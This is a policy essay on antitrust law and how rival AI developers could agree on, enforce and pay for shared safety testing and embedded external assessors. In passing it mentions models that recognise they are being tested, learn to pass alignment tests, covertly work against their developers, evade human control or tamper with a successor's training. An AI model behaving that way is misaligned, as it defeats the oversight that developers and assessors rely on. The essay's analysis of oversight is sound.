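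Felstead considers one type of agreement to hold models back, a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, but a high risk if they bind themselves by contract. The risk is somewhat lower if each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses, but one company's failed test would still hold up another's product.

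A promise not to release one's own model until it passes has no such effect, because B can keep selling while A fixes its model. A court could plausibly treat the promise as a quality standard and apply the rule of reason. But it would still be an agreement among rivals about when to sell, and the developers couldn't be sure how a court would classify it. Felstead also points out that the law discourages the terms that make a pause work. Firm commitments, duties to notify, checks and penalties make cheating harder, but they are also good evidence that the companies had an agreement.

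### Is the side payment legal?

The payment that makes a Coasean bargain possible could look to a judge like a company paying its rival to stay off the market. In the example, B pays A 8.5, A releases its model late, and B gains 4 in sales. Drug companies have made similar deals, in which the maker of a patented drug pays a competitor to delay a cheap copy. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should judge these deals under the rule of reason, and treated a large payment that the companies can't justify as a sign of harm to competition.

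B could justify its payment more easily if it paid for the test rather than the delay. Of A's cost of 12, the test accounts for 8 and lost sales for 4. If B pays the 8 for the test, A ends up 1 better off (8 + 5 − 12) and B gains 2, so both still want the deal. This works because A needs only 7 to break even. If the test cost 2 and the delay cost A 10 in sales, B could pay for the whole test and A would still be 5 short. B would then have to pay A for selling less, which is much harder to defend.

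### Existing protection

Congress has already reduced the legal risk of some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. Companies that have notified the government of the venture pay only actual damages if they lose, instead of three times as much. They can sometimes recover their legal fees if they win. In the example, the expected award falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the legal costs from 3.5 to 2.5, so A and B go ahead.

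The act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, which describes most shared testing fairly well. It expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, with time limits and a review, and could limit it to cases such as the discovery of a dangerous ability.

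Companies also used to have official guidelines. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. These described how officials would analyse a joint project and set out "safety zones" for projects they would normally leave alone. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that the document relied on outdated policy statements and had not kept up with the case law. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

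Restoring the old text might not help the largest developers much. One safety zone covered collaborations whose members together had at most 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly exceed the 20% limit, and the second zone would cover them only if officials counted companies such as Meta and xAI as close enough rivals. Felstead therefore wants new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research. In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on collaboration, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI developers.

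Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department says how it thinks the law applies and whether it currently intends to object. SAFA's planners could ask about their actual rules rather than cooperation in general. Felstead considers this more onerous than relying on guidelines, since the companies have to prepare a request for each proposal. A favourable letter also doesn't stop customers or state officials from suing.

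European law follows a similar pattern. The EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but makes an exception for those that promote technical progress and share the benefit with consumers, if they restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition in place. Under a 2023 regulation, joint research between competitors qualifies automatically if their combined market share is no more than 25%, unless they also agree on things like limiting output. The leading developers would probably exceed that share and have to defend their agreement on its merits. They would benefit from the regulation's premise, which Felstead quotes, that joint research is most useful when the partners have complementary skills. OpenAI, for example, valued Anthropic's tests partly because they covered areas OpenAI might not have thought of. Developers don't need an agreement for the evaluations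 that the EU's AI Act already requires.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from Banks' office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese theft of American models. Its supporters included Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Google's representative hoped the bill would help companies work together on standards and benchmarks as well as threats.

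The text of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) covers much more than theft. It contains two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance in good faith to test for, investigate or reduce certain AI security risks. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the release, development or use of AI for the same purpose, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. The department wouldn't have to approve the plan and couldn't make the notice public.

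The exemptions cover only the risks that the bill lists, including help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and models that evade human control. Tests for sabotage or deception would probably qualify. In their 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic tested whether models make up facts or flatter their users. Most tests of this kind wouldn't qualify, so companies would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law for them.

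The bill would make some side payments easier. It defines "assistance" to include hardware, software and staff, so B could lend A computing power for a test. But the first exemption doesn't allow companies to exchange information about prices or costs. A and B each need to know roughly what testing costs the other in order to agree on a payment, so they would have to guess, or share the information and risk breaking existing competition law.

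Companies would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. In the example, 4 of the 10 that B gains from A's test come from A's lost sales. B might care only about safety, but its lawyers would have to convince a judge of that. The exemption is a defence that companies raise after being sued, so it wouldn't spare them the cost of a lawsuit. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

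A similar House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), would give officials more control. Companies would have to notify the FTC as well, and either agency could seek an injunction if it decided that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That version would give companies less certainty but protect their customers better.

The exemption nearly passed as part of a larger law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The word "sought" in the headline suggests they couldn't keep it in the bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and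 Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). By early December, the press had not reported that Congress had enacted the exemption in any bill.

Even the law that inspired the exemption, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is temporary. It lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. In *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November that a stopgap measure kept the law's protections in place only until 11 December, and that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend them to 2035.

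### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

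The plaintiffs' evidence is largely public. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each endorsed it the same day. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the companies as accused of "publicly agreeing" to slow down. The plaintiffs will have to show that this was an agreement in the legal sense. Four executives can endorse an idea without promising each other anything, and American courts generally require more than similar behaviour to prove a conspiracy. Evidence of private commitments about when to release models or how fast to develop them would strengthen the case. The plaintiffs would also need to show that subscribers got less for their money, which may be difficult if the companies kept releasing better models.

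By early December the press had not reported a ruling. Even if the plaintiffs win, the decision may not affect shared testing much, because their complaint is about the pace of development. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. But the lawsuit was filed within a week of some public statements, and that will make any general counsel more nervous about a written contract.

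### Waivers, guidance or neither?

Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay, writing that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers, or at least enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In 2024 Anthropic had made a milder request, telling a federal agency that regulators should explain what coordination on safety existing law permits.

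Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Within days, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google.

The two positions can be reconciled by separating safety standards from limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wanted the leading developers to agree on both, ABC News reported. Developers can probably start on standards under existing law, but they would be taking a serious risk if they agreed on limits without a waiver.

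Other people distrust the request for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the political magazine *Washington Monthly*, called it "a ruse" and offered a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Altman's reply lends the charge some support, because if developers can work on safety without an exemption, those who ask for one must want to do something more. Rivals who may lawfully discuss how fast to move could end up protecting their profits. But Amodei said openly that he wanted limits on progress, so he was hardly hiding that part of the plan. The limits could still serve the companies rather than the public, even if the companies had good intentions.

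Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. Gomez of Cohere opposed a waiver for similar reasons. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by contrast, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argued that the proposed exemption would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

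Most of the antitrust specialists consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took a position between these. In its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, they considered what the law should do if developers agreed that safety required slowing or coordinating the release of new abilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. Two recommended business review letters. One of them hoped for "prompt (!)" replies, and also warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. A specialist who saw no need for an exemption thought a standards organisation might be able to address safety concerns under existing law, which would help SAFA.

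One specialist opposed letting antitrust officials weigh safety against harm to competition, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and the officials have no expertise in AI safety. If they accepted safety as a justification, other industries would cite their own social goals. The specialist still preferred guidance to a statute, because the agencies can change guidance more easily when the technology changes.

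Guidance seems the better remedy for shared testing, because the developers' main problem is uncertainty about the law, which probably already permits most of what they want to do. They have publicly exchanged tests, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without an exemption. A business review letter could settle much of the remaining doubt about unreleased models, and an outside tester could keep sensitive details from competitors. Guidance would help less with an agreed delay, because officials can promise not to sue but can't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

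Developers can often do without the delay clause. In the earlier example of trading one test for another, A and B each gained 3 whether or not they tested at the same time. Developers need to agree on timing when waiting itself improves safety, as in a pause to study a dangerous ability that several models are about to acquire. In that case, Congress could require the pause. Felstead points out that companies that stop because a statute requires it are not conspiring, though he thinks such a law is unlikely in the near term.

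## How could an agreement be checked, enforced and paid for?

Coase's farmer can check on the rancher by counting the steers, but an AI developer can't see what a rival does with a model before release. Even a lawful agreement to test is therefore worth little unless somebody can tell whether the companies are keeping it.

### Why "test before release" is hard to put in a contract

Suppose B pays A to "test its model before release". A could spend an afternoon testing and truthfully say that it had kept its promise. Test results depend on how hard the testers work to bring out everything the model can do. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than earlier models such as o1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR as saying it expected that more effort would have produced higher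 scores. In the running example, the test accounts for 8 of A's cost of 12. If A spent 1 on a superficial test instead, it would save 7, and its report to B could look the same.

B could ask for a fixed number of hours of testing or a named list of tests, but the two companies can't define an adequate test in a contract if they don't know what one looks like. A judge would have even more trouble deciding whether A had run one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

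The model also changes while people are testing it. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, during training, and OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4. Early tests leave time to fix faults, but customers get a later version. If the contract requires a new test after every change, A may never finish testing. If it requires only one test, A can test a harmless version and release another. The companies could agree on a threshold for retesting, such as a certain amount of further training, but A would then have a reason to stop just short of it.

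Release may be too late a deadline for testing anyway. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, points out that a company's staff often use a model long before the public does. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also tamper with its successor's training. The harm it could do depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. A contract covering them would have to regulate much of A's daily work.

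Even a careful test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that such recognition might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but its confidence rested partly on evidence that is unavailable before a release, namely weeks of public use without a major incident.

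B could therefore sue A for releasing an untested model, but would find it much harder to prove that A had tested carelessly.

### What can repeated dealing enforce?

Companies keep many promises that no court could enforce, because they want to go on doing business with each other. In the earlier example, A and B traded one test for another, with a three-in-four chance of another round. Keeping the promise was worth 12 to A and cheating only 10, because B would notice at once and stop testing.

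Now suppose that B notices a skipped test only with probability d. If A always skips, it gains 10 in every round until B finds out, which is worth on average

10 / (1 − ¾(1 − d)).

If B notices half the time, cheating is worth 16 and A will cheat. A keeps its promise only if B would notice more than 7/9 of the time, or about 78%. That seems far too much to expect of a rival that sees only the finished product. Most skipped tests leave no trace, since most models wouldn't have caused a serious accident anyway. An accident doesn't prove that A cheated either, because careful companies have accidents too.

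Reputation helps by adding people who might notice a broken promise and object. Staff who know their company skipped a test may resign or talk to a reporter, and customers or officials may then lose confidence in the company. This works best for public promises with visible results, such as publishing a report by a certain date. As with any repeated deal, it works badly when a company expects few further rounds, for example because it is short of money and may not survive to the next one.

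The punishment in the example is also strange, since B punishes A by no longer testing B's own model. A company that cares about safety wouldn't want to do that, and A may know it. B would do better to threaten something that doesn't endanger anyone, such as taking money that A has deposited in advance.

Suppose each company leaves a deposit with a third party, which gives the money to charity if the company is caught skipping a test. If a company gains 7 by skipping and the checker catches half of those that skip, the deposit has to exceed 14 to outweigh the gain. A bigger deposit can't make up for every weakness in the checking. If the checker catches only 10% of cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of companies that did test, cheating raises the chance of losing the deposit by just 5 percentage points, so the deposit has to exceed 140. A company that keeps its word would then expect to lose at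 least 7 per model through false accusations, which is more than the 3 it gains from the agreement, so no company would sign. The companies need a checker that is usually right, and that requires access to the inside of each company.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors have worked with developers for years, but the early arrangements were of little use to rival developers. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described that work as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies and no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release.

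Such restrictions lasted until recently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR and to redact any part of it. It did neither. But if a company can suppress reviews, the public can't tell how many unfavourable ones it has suppressed, so favourable ones are less reassuring.

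Anthropic gave up the veto in its new arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can still require the six team members to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

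The two reports METR published on 5 November, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, show what such access can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen people, studied internal data and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

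Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

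This is a reasonable compromise for a bargain between rivals, because B needs to know only whether A kept its promise, not how A's model works. But B can't examine the evidence itself, so it has to trust METR's judgement.

METR used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Its private report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A competitor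 reading the public report could not have discovered this.

OpenAI was more cautious. In September it listed four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and published seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

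Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI would notice. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

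Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give enough detail to compare their terms with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
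| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company can redact | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the assessor say how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which would draw attention to any problem OpenAI was trying to conceal.

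The restriction on Transluce matters most for an agreement on pre-deployment testing. An unreleased model is used only inside the company, so Transluce couldn't publish a warning about it in time. Transluce will send its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety. The committee could act on them, but a rival that had paid for the test would learn nothing until the model was on sale.

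Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what he had promised, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable. Critics noticed the shortfall within days because both the promise and the pilot's terms were public. So far OpenAI has received some bad press, which is usually about the largest penalty from reputational damage alone. Transluce and OpenAI do plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

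### One assessor for several rivals

Each of the 2026 agreements is between one developer and one assessor. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett described how a single auditor could serve several developers. Their scheme for pausing work after a failed test has four versions, which rely on public pressure, a contract among the developers, a shared auditor or a law. With a shared auditor, the developers don't have to inspect each other's models or take each other's word for the results, though some antitrust risk remains.

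Rival developers have since shown that they will accept the same assessor. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported privately to each company and published a joint report. It now has people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore share an assessor, but they have not publicly made each other any promise for it to check.

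If the companies shared an assessor, it could test their models equally hard, so that "tested" would mean the same thing at each company. It could warn everyone about a fault it had found in several companies' models. It might also notice that a model behaved well in its maker's tests but not in a rival's, which would suggest that the model had learned to recognise its maker's tests.

The assessor could also remove the fear of being the only one to test. In the example, a company that tests while its rival skips loses 7. The assessor could have both companies hand over their models on the same day and begin only when it had both, so neither would have to go first. Afterwards, it could tell each company only that the other had kept its promise.

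### What could compromise the assessor?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

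At present, companies have more influence over assessors through access than through money. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests to see more. An assessor that hopes to return next year has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company, even if nobody mentions it.

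A joint contract could reduce this pressure. Suppose four developers appoint an assessor for three years, and none can dismiss it without the consent of the other three. The assessor could then criticise one company without losing its job, because the other three would probably want to keep it. This protection depends on the companies' rivalry, so it would fail if all four preferred a lenient assessor.

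There is good evidence that how companies choose and pay auditors affects what the auditors report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. AI developers could set up a similar fund, but few organisations can assess a frontier model, so there would be few auditors to choose from at random.

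Assessors may also hope to work for the companies they assess, or to be bought by one. OpenAI's rules for its pilot cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an assessor and a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but an assessor that knows such an offer is possible may find it harder to criticize a developer bluntly.

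Protecting developers' secrets is another difficulty. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename so that colleagues don't learn which developer made it. This protects the companies but makes comparison harder, because researchers who aren't allowed to discuss A's model with the team studying B's can't easily spot a fault that the two models share. A common assessor would need at least a few people who could see everything.

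Those people and their computers would be an attractive target. METR (2026) reported two near misses earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, and it has since spent more on security. A successful attack on an assessor with four clients could expose the plans of all four, so each client might withhold more information from a shared assessor than from its own.

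### How should they split the bill?

Donors currently pay for much of METR's work. If developers want to jointly test every major model, they will have to pay for most of the testing themselves and agree on how to split the cost.

In an invented example with three new developers, X, Y and Z, a common battery of tests costs $9 million to build. Running it on their own models costs X and Y $3 million each and costs Z $6 million because its models are larger. If each company builds its own battery, X and Y pay $12 million each and Z pays $15 million, for a total of $39 million. If they build one together, the total is $21 million.

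| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tests alone | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| They split the battery equally | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| They split the whole bill by revenue | 2.1 | 2.1 | 16.8 |
| They split only the battery by revenue | 3.9 | 3.9 | 13.2 |

The simplest rule is for each company to pay for its own runs and a third of the battery. This gives the same split as the Shapley value, a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. If the companies joined one at a time and each paid what it added to the bill, the first would pay for the whole battery as well as its own runs, and the others would pay only for their runs. That would be unfair to whoever came first, so the Shapley value is the average of what each company would pay over every possible order. Z comes first in two of the six orders. It pays 15 in those and 6 in the other four, which averages 9. X and Y each average 6.

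Under this rule, no company or pair of companies would save money by leaving. X and Y together pay 12 but would pay 15 if they left as a pair. X and Z together pay 15 but would pay 18 if they left as a pair, and the same is true of Y and Z.

X and Y might still object that Z is much richer. Suppose the three companies' revenues are in the ratio 1:1:8 and they split the whole 21 in that ratio. Z would owe 16.8, more than the 15 it would pay alone, so it would leave. X and Y would then have to build the battery without Z and pay 7.5 each, so a rule meant to help them would leave them paying more than the 6 each they would owe under the equal split.

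The three companies can take some account of revenue without driving Z away by applying the ratio only to the battery. Z then pays a total of 13.2 and still saves 1.8. But the three together save 18, and Z may think a tenth of that is too little, since it pays most of the bill. The equal split gives each company 6, which is easier to defend.

Once the battery exists, its owners have a financial reason to admit more members, because a fourth developer would cut each company's equal share of the cost from 3 to 2.25. But they must be able to keep the battery from developers that don't pay. If Z could download it for free, it would pay only 6 for its own runs and refuse to pay 9. The companies could agree to build nothing until everyone has signed, but it is hard to believe they would follow that rule, and it gives each of them a veto.

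The calculation also assumes that every company would pay for its own thorough tests without an agreement. A developer that would rather not test would spend nothing, so joining an agreement can't save it money, however the cost is shared. It needs some other reason to test, which a government can supply.

### How government changes the fallback

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has already changed what developers must do if they reach no agreement with each other. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord includes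 Meta, which SAFA's planners did not expect to cover in their first round of evaluations.

If X, Y and Z all have to commission an assessment, they no longer need to negotiate over whether to test. They only have to bargain over saving money, which companies are good at. Each can pay for its own assessment, at a cost of 12, 12 and 15, or they can share one, at a cost of 6, 6 and 9. A company that stays out of the joint scheme still has to be assessed, so it can't leave the work to the others.

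How much this helps depends on what counts as an audit. If the White House would accept an auditor who asks a few questions and charges 1, each company's fallback costs only 1, and paying 6 for a share of a thorough battery of tests would look expensive. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could decide that missing a deadline was worth the embarrassment.

Legislation could set a higher minimum. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

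In September 2025 Senator Hawley and a Democratic colleague, Richard Blumenthal, introduced an earlier bill with a similar purpose, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. In the first example, A's test cost it a net $7 million, so skipping the test would stop being worthwhile after about a week of fines. The federal bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

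A bill can influence companies without passing. Suppose each developer expects a compulsory scheme to cost it 10 a year, and thinks a credible industry scheme would reduce the chance of such a law from 50% to 20%. The industry scheme is then worth 3 a year to each developer, apart from any effect on safety. But a developer that refuses to join also gains the 3, so the threat of a law gives it little reason to help. The threat would work better if the law exempted only the members of an approved scheme. Officials would still have to judge whether the scheme was good enough, because companies trying to avoid a law will want to offer the least that satisfies Congress.

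### Should the law replace the bargain?

Hawley's position is consistent, since he would deny the leading companies an antitrust exemption to coordinate and make them submit to the government instead. A law can bind developers within its reach that would never sign a private agreement, and it can protect people whom the companies have no reason to consider. Inspectors with legal powers don't need a company's invitation, which answers the strongest part of Gyges's criticism. In his September pledge, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

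However, Cotra's point about the state of the science applies to legislators as much as to companies. If Congress had written the tests of 2024 into law, developers might still be spending money on tests that every current model passes. A law could avoid this by leaving the details to an agency, but the agency would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for developers or the few organisations that assess them. Companies could also influence the law. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

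Cotra argues for making the evidence about risk public so that people can work out what good standards would be. A law could require this without specifying the tests. It could require every frontier developer to admit an approved assessor, protect the assessor from dismissal, and allow the assessor to tell the public and other developers whether the company had done the agreed tests. The developers could then bargain over what they understand better than Congress does, such as which tests to build, how to divide the cost and how to share results.

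SAFA is modeled on FINRA, which brokerage firms pay for and help to run. But federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. SAFA's planners intended to begin without compulsory membership or government oversight. They could copy FINRA's rulebook and committees, but a developer that disliked the rules would be free to leave.

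Government pressure already seems to have influenced the companies. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Anthropic cited both the accord and its own promise when it gave METR access. But neither company has publicly made its testing conditional on the other's.
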